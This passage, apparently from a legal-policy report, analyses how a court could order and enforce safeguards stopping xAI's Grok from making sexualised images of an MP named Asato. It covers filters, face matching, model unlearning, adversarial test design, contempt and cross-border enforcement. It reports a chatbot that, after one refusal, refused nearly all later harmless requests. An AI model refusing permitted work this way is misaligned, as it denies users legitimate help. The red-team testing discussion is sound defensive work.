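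The same study calculated how much of the visible person, excluding the face, was bare skin. xAI could use a measure like this to block any edit that showed more skin than the original photograph. This would work for the bikini pictures, but for something like the assault video xAI would need a filter that can recognise what is happening in a scene.

Filters of this kind flag some harmless images and miss some they should catch. *VisualErase* (2026), a paper on removing subjects from image models, found that NudeNet, a nudity detector, often flagged censored or non-explicit pictures. In *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of "nudified" images on the forum 4chan, researchers trained a detector that made no mistakes when tested on 42 images. But that is a small test, and a detector with a true error rate of 7% would have about a one in twenty chance of getting all 42 right.

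OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* gives the most useful public figures for a complete system. OpenAI checks the request, any uploaded picture and the finished image. It tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. In the sexual category, the share of prompts that produced a forbidden image that got past every check was 0.52% for one version of the model, 1.04% for the other and 2.07% for the previous model.

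Those percentages would fit one, two and four failures in a test of only 193 prompts. OpenAI notes that the differences are not statistically significant. It puts "compromising depictions of real people" in a separate category that also includes material such as religious satire. In that category, the two new versions failed on 1.64% and 1.53% of prompts. The figures suggest that a well-resourced developer can reduce failures to one or two per hundred difficult requests, but they do not measure how often such a system would fail to protect one particular woman.

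### Recognising Asato's face

xAI would need face matching to single out Asato in a photograph. The software turns a face into a list of numbers, called a template, and measures how similar two templates are. If a face in an uploaded or generated image scores above a chosen threshold against Asato's stored template, the software treats it as hers. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but more misses.

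NIST, the US standards agency, recommends a threshold of this kind for automated uses where false matches must be rare. It also runs the leading tests of face matching. In those tests, an Iris ID algorithm set to allow one false match in a million comparisons missed 1.08% of true matches between border photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. It ranked only 112th of more than 350 algorithms.

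Border photographs usually show one person facing a camera. A generated video might show Asato from the side or resemble her only loosely, and there is no natural point where a poor likeness becomes a picture of her. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) deals with this by reporting the share of pictures that match a person at each of many thresholds. If an order protected any image that a reasonable viewer would recognise as Asato, the experts would have to find the threshold closest to viewers' judgements. Matching should work better on the photograph a user uploads, because that is a real picture of her.

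False matches are more likely for some people than for others. The NIST scientist Patrick Grother has shown that photos of twins or siblings can get match scores similar to those for photos of one person, and NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports that error rates vary by age, sex and race. Grok might repeatedly block edits by a woman who looked like Asato.

A worked example shows what small percentages can mean at scale. All the inputs are invented.

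- Users make 10,000 attempts to get a forbidden picture of Asato, and the safeguards miss 0.5% of them. Then 10,000 × 0.005 = 50 images get through.
- Grok handles 5 million edits a day, and the face check wrongly matches one in 100,000. Then 5,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 50 edits of other people's pictures are wrongly blocked every day.

If ten of that day's edits were real attempts to target Asato and the check caught them all, five out of every six blocks would be mistakes. A stricter threshold, with one false match in a million, would reduce the wrongful blocks to five a day but let more pictures of Asato through. xAI could instead run the face check only on edits that another filter had already marked as sexualised. If those made up 2% of the total, or 100,000 a day, the original threshold would wrongly block about one edit a day.

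### Protecting one woman or everyone

With the checks in that order, xAI has already identified the picture as sexualised by the time the software compares faces. If xAI also knows that the picture shows a real person, the only effect of the face check is to allow the edit when that person is not Asato.

The alternative is for Grok to refuse to sexualise any real person. It would have to judge whether a photograph shows a real person, but not who it is. xAI's January restriction on the Grok account was a rule of this kind. It covered real people in general, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). OpenAI was stricter when it launched its video generator, restricting uploads that showed any photorealistic person, whatever the user's purpose, according to its *Sora 2* safety document.

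A general rule also avoids most of the biometric problem. Asato can consent to face matching, but the other people whose faces xAI scans have not, and some of them have never used Grok. In Bridges (2019), a challenge to South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition, the High Court held that the police had processed sensitive biometric data about everyone the cameras scanned, not just people on the watchlist. The police are subject to separate data protection rules, but the reasoning applies easily to a company that scans uploads for one face.

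xAI would therefore need an exception in Article 9 that covered all those other people. It might argue that it was preventing unlawful acts or dealing with a legal claim, but it would have to show that the scanning was necessary. That would be difficult if a general refusal could protect Asato without identifying anybody.

The general rule would also block harmless edits, such as a swimwear company's changes to its own catalogue or a man's attempt to see himself in new trunks. A judge might also hesitate to order protection for millions of people in a claim brought by one. The order could instead prohibit sexualised images of Asato and leave the method to xAI, which could adopt the general rule as the simplest way to comply.

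That works only if the order is limited to sexualised images. To prevent every manipulated image of Asato without recognising her, Grok would have to stop editing pictures of real people. xAI would almost certainly choose face matching instead. The broader order that most reports describe would therefore probably lead to more biometric scanning and restrict more speech. For a narrow order, a general refusal with a name check looks like the better solution.

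### Removing a person from the model

Filters leave the image model unchanged, but researchers have also tried to remove a subject by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *VisualErase*, for instance, used 50 examples to remove the singer Taylor Swift from an older image model. Each example replaced her with a different person while keeping the pose, clothing and scene.

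Removing nudity is harder. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) tested several methods on a video model. The best one, which changed the model's weights, still left nudity in 11.1% of the test outputs. An earlier method that also changed the weights left it in 18.6%, and two that only steered the model during generation left it in 48.7% and 55.5%. *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (2025) had more success with steering, reducing nudity on sexual prompts from 24.74% to 10.26% in an older model. These tests used different prompts from OpenAI's, so the results are not directly comparable, but a safeguard that failed on one request in ten would hardly be effective by itself.

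Researchers have had better results with named people. In the same video study, the best method cut the average score for how strongly five public figures appeared from 0.50 to 0.02. But *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) explains that removing one person can alter pictures of another, because models learn many features that faces have in common. Removing Bruce Lee with an earlier method shifted pictures of Tom Cruise by 13.11 on a standard measure of image change, compared with 5.89 for the paper's own method.

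The evidence comes from tests on a few very famous people. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) criticises an earlier test for using only three celebrities, all white men, and uses four itself. A backbench MP is a different case because a model may have learned little about her that could be removed.

Grok could also produce Asato's likeness from a photograph supplied by a user, even if its weights held no information about her appearance. *PIU* (2026) describes removing identities from models that work from a face as "largely underexplored". *IREU* (2026) alters the part of the model that converts an uploaded photograph into numbers, so that pictures of a chosen person no longer produce that person's likeness, while pictures of other people still work. This is closer to what Asato needs, but the model would have to respond differently to her face than to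 everyone else's, so the biometric objection might still apply. For now, changing the weights is at most a backup for filters.

### What a test can prove

Suppose an expert makes 300 independent attempts to get a forbidden image and Grok blocks them all. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The expert can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When there are no failures, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

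A test that allows no failures can be unfair to xAI. A system that failed 0.5% of the time would meet a 1% limit, yet it would get through 300 attempts without a failure only about 22% of the time. A larger test can allow some failures. With 3,000 attempts and up to 20 failures allowed, the same system would pass about 92% of the time, while one at the 1% limit would pass less than 5% of the time.

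The arithmetic assumes that one attempt does not influence the next. In *The Violation State* (2026), a chatbot that had refused one request then refused 116 of 120 harmless image requests in the same conversations, including one for a picture of a coffee cup. It refused none of 40 in fresh conversations. An expert who made all 300 attempts in a single chat might therefore be measuring the effect of the first refusal. Each attempt needs a new conversation, and the prompts and photographs should vary.

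The result also applies only to requests like those in the test. Three hundred blunt requests with the same press photograph would reveal little about video or indirect wording. The expert also cannot test two filters separately and multiply their failure rates, because a vague request that produces a poor likeness might get past both the name check and the face check. If each filter missed 10% of attempts, multiplying would give a combined failure rate of 1%, which is correct only if their mistakes are unrelated.

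The test should also measure the effect on pictures of other people. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) offers a simple design. After removing one celebrity from a model, the researchers generated 64 pictures of each of four others and checked whether a face classifier still recognised them. For Asato, the comparison group should include women who look like her. People who do not know which version of Grok made a picture should judge the doubtful cases, because an automated detector might make the same mistakes as the filter it was checking.

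### Who should run the tests

| Tester | Access needed | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asato's experts | Free and paid accounts on every version of Grok | They see what users see | They cannot see why a request failed, and xAI may suspend their accounts |
| xAI | Its own systems | It can test a model before release and use real requests | It chooses the test and reports its own result |
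| Independent expert | Protected accounts, model versions, filter settings and logs of blocked requests | The expert can check the company's figures | The expert depends on xAI's cooperation |

Outsiders can partly check Grok's output without xAI's help. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that about half of the images in its sample of 20,000 from the @grok account showed people in minimal clothing around the end of December. By 13–14 January the share was below 10%. This is good evidence of a change on X, but like the press investigations, the study could not count refused requests or private pictures.

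xAI can fill those gaps, but the Amsterdam case showed the danger of relying on a company's own test, because the companies there had checked only one version of Grok. An independent expert is the best choice for a court. Each side could propose prompts, and the expert could keep some of them secret so that xAI didn't adjust its filters to pass the test.

xAI can hardly object in principle. It and X Corp. have promised the Privacy Commissioner of Canada a yearly audit of Grok's safeguards by an independent third party, including statistics on their effectiveness, as well as quarterly reports. Those audits concern sexualised deepfakes in general. An English order could use the same auditor and add a test for Asato.

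### Testing without committing a crime

A tester who asks Grok for an intimate image of Asato without her consent may commit an offence even if Grok refuses, because English law now covers requesting such an image as well as creating one. Grok could also pass a test of its output filter and still have created an intimate image inside xAI's systems, because the filter inspects a picture only after the model has made it.

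Asato's consent would largely solve this problem, because both offences require that she did not consent. Grok cannot detect her consent, so it would not distort the results, provided the testers do not use any exception the order makes for pictures she permits. The consent should be in writing and specify who may make the requests, who may see the results and when the expert must delete them. She should also be able to withdraw it.

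But this would require Asato, who sued over degrading pictures, to approve thousands of attempts to make more, and her protection should not depend on that. The expert could instead divide the test in two. Harmless requests, such as for a picture of Asato giving a speech, would show whether the software recognises her. The sexualised requests could be for pictures of adult volunteers who had consented. Passing both parts would not prove that the checks work together, so the expert might still want a small final test with Asato's agreement.

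Another practical advantage of a general rule against sexualising anyone is that volunteers could test nearly the whole system, leaving only the name check for Asato. No adult's consent would make it lawful to try to produce sexual images of children, so the test must exclude such attempts.

An expert who tests without consent might claim a reasonable excuse, but a court could reject it, and the expert should not have to risk prosecution every three months. The British government announced in November 2025 that it would let authorised organisations test AI models for safeguards against child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Such authorisation would be a safer basis for tests that volunteers cannot cover.

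### Whether a measure can be "permanent"

Grok's image feature ran on another company's model in August 2024, on xAI's Aurora from December 2024 and on Grok Imagine from July 2025. OpenAI has updated its image model just as quickly. It published the safety document for *ChatGPT Images 2.0* in April 2026, and its *Deployment safety* page already lists version 2.6.

When a model is replaced, any safeguard trained into it is lost, and repeating the training on the new model may not reproduce the result. In *Modal Aphasia*, refusal rates varied significantly between training runs, and whether a model refused the rare expression depended on chance. A separate filter can be kept when the model changes, but its error rate may change. For example, a filter that xAI built for still pictures may do badly on video.

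"Permanent" can therefore describe xAI's duty to protect Asato, but not any particular piece of software. A good test result is evidence about the model and filters the expert tested, so it loses most of its value when xAI replaces either. The stored template of Asato's face would also need renewing as she ages. NIST tests face matching separately on photographs taken at least 12 years apart, and an order without an end date could last longer than that.

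## How the order could be enforced against an American company

Even a well-drafted, testable order would still depend on xAI obeying it. The High Court could hold xAI, a Nevada company, in contempt, but English officers can seize only property in Britain, and American judges would decide whether to help enforce the order.

### Whether xAI has accepted the court's authority

To sue a company abroad, a claimant usually needs permission to serve the claim form there. She must show that she has a serious case, that it has one of the links to England listed in the court rules, and that England is the right place for the trial. Google contested these points in Vidal-Hall v Google (2015), when three Safari users sued it over secret tracking. The Court of Appeal let the case go ahead, holding that misuse of private information counts as a tort for this purpose. The rules now also list privacy claims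 in which the claimant suffers harm in England. Asato lives and works in England, so she should have had little difficulty getting permission.

xAI has probably lost its chance to object anyway. Under Part 11 of the Civil Procedure Rules, a defendant that disputes the court's jurisdiction must normally apply within 14 days of acknowledging the claim, and can hold back its defence until a judge has ruled. If it makes no application, the court treats it as having accepted jurisdiction. xAI filed a full defence, and the Reuters report in Claims Journal mentions no challenge.

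xAI has fought harder in the United States over where a case should be heard. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in January over similar pictures. xAI countersued almost immediately, citing terms of service that require disputes with X to be heard in Texas, as Fortune (2026) reports. Asato also has an X account, but xAI should have raised any such clause before it defended her claim in London.

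### When the UK GDPR covers a foreign company

By accepting the court's jurisdiction, xAI did not concede that the UK GDPR applies to it. Article 3 covers a foreign company if it processes data in the context of the activities of an establishment in the United Kingdom, such as a branch. Even without a UK establishment, the company is covered if it uses data about people in the country in connection with offering them goods or services, or monitoring their behaviour there.

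Asato's best argument seems to be that xAI offers services in Britain, since it makes Grok available to the public there and sells subscriptions. xAI could reply that Asato was the subject of the pictures, not the customer who ordered them. But Article 3 requires only that the processing be "related to" the offer, and altering photographs was part of the service. In Soriano v Forensic News (2021), the Court of Appeal let a British man pursue a data protection claim against an American news website that had written about him, although it had only a handful of paying supporters in Britain and Europe. The judges decided only that his case was arguable, but xAI's commercial connection with Britain is much stronger than the website's.

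Monitoring is a less natural fit. The leading case is the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), about an American company that collects billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells searches of them to police and security agencies. The tribunal held that software can monitor people without a human watching, and that Article 3 also covers a company whose processing relates to monitoring by somebody else. According to Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026), the judges compared Clearview's system to CCTV, which monitors people as soon as it starts recording, even if nobody looks at the footage.

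Grok may have taken pictures of Asato from the internet, but to make an image rather than to build a record of what she does. A judge would have to define monitoring even more broadly than the tribunal did to include that.

The ruling may not last, because Clearview appealed and the Court of Appeal heard the case on 19–21 October (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview argued that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The court appears not to have ruled yet. If Clearview wins on monitoring, Asato could still rely on the offer of services. Clearview's other main argument, that its customers are foreign law enforcement agencies, has no bearing on Grok.

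If Article 3 did not cover xAI, Asato would have to rely on an injunction based on her privacy claim.

### From a breach to a penalty

Suppose that a judge has ordered xAI not to generate sexualised images of Asato, and the @grok account then posts one.

To be enforceable through contempt proceedings, the order should carry a penal notice. This is a prominent warning on the front page that disobeying the order can lead to a fine, confiscation of assets or imprisonment, and that directors and officers are also at risk. Asato's lawyers would also have to serve the order personally, unless the judge allowed another method, such as delivery to xAI's English solicitors.

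Asato would then apply to the court in the same case. Her application must identify the order and set out each alleged breach, with sworn evidence. She would not need permission to apply, and the state would not bring the case for her. She would have to prove the contempt beyond reasonable doubt, the criminal standard, although at the trial of her original claim she would only have to show that her case is more likely than not.

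To prove a breach over a single picture, Asato would have to show that Grok made it after the order took effect, and that it depicts her and falls within the forbidden category. A public reply from @grok would prove much of this, but a file found on another website would not, because somebody could have made it with a different tool or before the order. xAI's logs might show where the picture came from, but a defendant accused of contempt can refuse to supply evidence against itself. Asato therefore has good reason to want regular reports written into the order from the start.

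The hardest legal point is what xAI must know to be in contempt. In Navigator Equities v Deripaska (2021), the Court of Appeal said that someone in contempt must know of the order and what they are doing, but need not realise that their conduct breaks the order. That test is easy to apply to a person who publishes a photograph, but when Grok makes a picture automatically, possibly nobody at xAI knows it exists.

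Asato could cite a 1994 House of Lords decision that held a concrete supplier in contempt after its employees made a market-sharing deal prohibited by a court order. The company was liable even though it had told employees not to make such deals and its management did not know about this one. xAI would argue that its case is different because those employees knew what they were agreeing to, while software has no such knowledge. No English court seems to have decided how the 1994 decision applies to an image generator.

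A judge could avoid much of the problem by forbidding xAI to operate Grok without specified checks, or to leave a picture up after a complaint. People decide whether to do these things, so Asato could prove knowledge in the ordinary way. This is another reason to combine a ban on the images with duties like these.

### Fines, assets and directors

The High Court can impose an unlimited fine for contempt, which would go to the state, not to Asato. A judge would consider how serious the breach was, whether it was deliberate, and how quickly xAI corrected it. A single prohibited image after months of compliance might lead to no penalty beyond legal costs.

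If xAI kept disobeying, the court could order sequestration, in which court-appointed officers take control of a company's property until it complies. This can put severe pressure on a business with offices and bank accounts in England.

The court can also punish directors with up to two years in prison, but not merely for holding the title. Under the Court of Appeal's 1990 decision in Attorney General for Tuvalu v Philatelic Distribution Corporation, a director who knows of an order must take reasonable steps to see that the company obeys it, and is liable for wilfully failing to do so. Asato would have to show who at xAI had that responsibility. Musk's control of the wider group would not by itself show that he did.

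A director who lives abroad can still face contempt proceedings in England. In Dar Al Arkan v Al Refai (2014), the Court of Appeal allowed them against a director in Saudi Arabia. But English police can't arrest someone in Texas, and extradition for civil contempt is very unlikely, so a prison sentence would matter mainly to an executive who wanted to visit Britain.

English law has no general equivalent of the daily penalty in the Amsterdam order. A judge normally sets a fine only after finding a breach, but can suspend a punishment on condition that the company then complies. Asato could get closer to the Dutch model through a settlement in which xAI promised to pay a fixed sum for each breach. Since the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in Cavendish v Makdessi, English courts enforce such clauses if the sum protects a legitimate interest and is not out of all proportion to it. If xAI broke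 the agreement, she could sue for the sum as a debt, on the civil standard of proof, and keep the money.

### What the court could reach in Britain

Damages are the simplest part of a judgment to enforce, if xAI has something to seize. In October Oliver Griffiths, who runs online safety at Ofcom, told a House of Lords committee that recovering an unpaid fine is "relatively straightforward" when the company has British assets (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Ofcom gets a judgment for the debt and sends in bailiffs. If the company has no British assets, Ofcom may need private specialists abroad and a foreign court willing to recognise the judgment.

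Ofcom, the regulator, had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers under the Online Safety Act, worth more than £7 million in total. Only two providers had paid, and their £135,000 was less than 2% of that total. But most of the providers were small and based overseas. SpaceX has far more to lose in Britain than they do, and Griffiths expects larger firms to be more likely to pay.

The reports of Asato's case do not identify any British office, staff or bank account belonging to xAI itself. Its income from British subscribers is a more promising target. A court can make a third party debt order, which requires someone in England who owes the debtor money to pay the creditor instead. This would work against an English payment company holding xAI's takings, but not against a foreign app store that collected the subscriptions and paid xAI in the United States.

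Asato could not collect from a local representative either. The UK GDPR requires many foreign controllers to appoint one, but the High Court held in Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2021) that a representative is not liable for the controller's breaches.

SpaceX also sells Starlink internet connections in Britain, and X earns advertising revenue there. English law treats each company in a group as a separate legal person, so a judgment against xAI does not let bailiffs take another company's equipment or money. Common ownership still gives SpaceX a commercial reason to make sure xAI obeys an English court.

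The separation also limits the order's reach, because English judges are reluctant to hold people and companies abroad in contempt for what they do there if they are not parties to the case. X's Irish company would not have to block Grok's replies just because a judge had ordered xAI to stop making them. If Asato wants to bind the Irish company, she would do best to make it a defendant. She normally has six years from the events to sue, although adding a company to the present case would take time and money.

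### Taking an English judgment to the United States

If xAI refused to comply and had too little property in Britain, Asato would have to go to an American court. Britain and the United States have no treaty for enforcing ordinary civil judgments. State law mostly governs enforcement, and Nevada, California and Texas all have versions of a uniform statute on foreign money judgments.

| Part of the English judgment | How American courts treat it | Asato's prospects |
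|---|---|---|
| Damages | State statutes generally enforce foreign money judgments, with exceptions | Fair, unless free-speech law gets in the way |
| Contempt fine | The statutes exclude fines and penalties | Very poor |
| Injunction or compliance order | The statutes do not cover it; a judge may enforce it out of respect for the foreign court | Poor |

xAI's defence in London could hurt it here. One common objection to a foreign judgment is that the foreign court had no authority over the defendant, and a company that has argued the merits of its case there can seldom make that objection.

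Free speech is a larger obstacle. The SPEECH Act, a 2010 federal law, stops American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as well as American law does, or the defendant would have lost under American law too. Congress passed it to protect writers from English libel judgments, but it defines defamation broadly, to include "similar" claims that speech is false, has caused emotional distress or has shown a person in a false light.

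xAI would argue that a claim over fake and distressing pictures fits that description. Asato could answer that she is suing over the use of her private information and personal data, and that it makes no difference whether anybody believed the pictures. The argument that helps her avoid xAI's main defence in London would therefore also help her in America, though the reference to emotional distress makes it far from safe.

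xAI's best authority on the substance would be Hustler Magazine v Falwell (1988). The pornographic magazine published a crude sexual parody of the preacher Jerry Falwell, and the US Supreme Court held unanimously that he could not recover damages for emotional distress, because nobody could reasonably have taken it as fact. xAI makes a very similar argument when it claims that the remaining images of Asato are "fictitious and implausible". An American judge might well refuse to enforce an award for the swastika picture on this ground.

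The public policy argument is weaker for intimate images. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law, makes it a crime to publish certain intimate deepfakes without consent, so a court could hardly say that suppressing them offends American public policy. An ordinary bikini picture probably falls outside that law. An award for the assault video would be easier to defend if the English judgment set out the damages for each image separately.

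American courts have been reluctant to enforce foreign injunctions against internet companies. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia or pay a daily penalty. An American judge declared the order unenforceable under the First Amendment, but an appeals court later dismissed Yahoo's case without deciding whether the order could be enforced. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada ordered Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide, and a federal court in California blocked enforcement in the United States. The California court relied on a statute that protects internet companies from liability for other people's content. xAI could invoke the same statute, but it would have to persuade the court that images generated by its own software count as other people's content.

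If an American court refused to enforce the English order, the order would still stand. The Canadian courts kept their order against Google in force after the California ruling, and Google still had a business in Canada to protect.

The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, which requires member countries to enforce each other's civil judgments, gives Asato almost no help. It took effect in the United Kingdom in July 2025, but the United States has signed it and apparently not ratified it. The convention also excludes privacy and defamation. A judgment based only on data protection could arguably fall outside the privacy exclusion, which could one day help Asato enforce it against assets in the EU, but not in Nevada.

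### What the British regulators could do

The two British regulators can act for everybody in the country, so they could secure a broader change than Asato's lawsuit. The Information Commissioner's Office has the powers closer to the order Asato seeks. It is investigating xAI and X's Irish company, and can issue an enforcement notice requiring a company to change how it uses personal data. It can also fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

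Those powers depend on Article 3, as Asato's data protection claim does. According to *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope* (Crane, 2026), the regulator fined Clearview in May 2022 and was still arguing in October 2026 about whether it had the power to do so. That case is now formally against the regulator's successor, the Information Commission. If xAI fought the regulator for as long, Asato's lawsuit could finish before that dispute did.

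Negotiation may be quicker. The regulator announced in October that ten AI developers had changed their data practices (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). It does not appear to have announced any outcome from the Grok investigation.

Ofcom can impose larger fines, but its case covers only X, which is a less suitable target. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Online Safety Act did not extend to the generation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. Ofcom could therefore make X do more to stop the pictures spreading without affecting Grok's own app.

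By 14 October, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) records that it had dropped its work on children's access to pornography for now, after X fixed a gap in its age checks. Ofcom is now focusing on illegal content, including intimate images, and aims to give another update by the end of the year. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

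In a serious case Ofcom can also ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it. These measures can work even when the target has no British assets, because they bind other businesses. But Griffiths told the Lords committee that Ofcom can't seek them for an unpaid fine alone. It has to show a continuing breach, so a company that complies in time can avoid the block and still leave the fine unpaid. He suggested that Parliament might change this.

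General rules are also tightening. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Such measures could reduce how many people see a new picture of Asato, if it met the legal definition, but would not stop Grok from making it.

### Lawsuits that bind the company at home

An American court can enforce its own judgment against xAI without anyone having to recognise it first. It can also set a daily fine in advance to force a company to comply, which an English court generally won't do.

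The most advanced private case may be a proposed class action in California by women who say Grok made sexual deepfakes of them. A federal judge refused xAI's requests to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The case can now proceed in California, but the ruling does not indicate who will win. A settlement or injunction that changed Grok for all users would also protect Asato, but she would have no right to enforce it.

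Public authorities have also sued. Baltimore did so in March, as JURIST notes, and Oregon and Virginia announced coordinated lawsuits on 23 November. Both states are suing X Corp., SpaceX and the two former xAI companies. An injunction against all four would cover both the company that makes the pictures and the one that runs the platform, avoiding the gap between them in Asato's case.

Virginia's only claim is that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards, Robinson explains. The companies could in principle fix that by describing the safeguards honestly, without improving them. Oregon also alleges that the failure to build safeguards was unconscionable, which gives its court a more direct reason to order changes to the product.

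Oregon can seek up to $25,000 for each wilful violation and Virginia up to $2,500, and both want injunctions. The total might be small for SpaceX if a court counted one violation per misleading statement, but could be enormous if it counted one per affected user. The companies may try to move the cases to federal court, which would delay any ruling on Grok's design.

More states could follow, since 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI about Grok in January. However, their laws protect their own consumers, and the First Amendment applies in all of these cases. An American judge might order xAI to stop Grok from undressing people in photographs, but seems very unlikely to order the company to stop it from generating images of a British politician.
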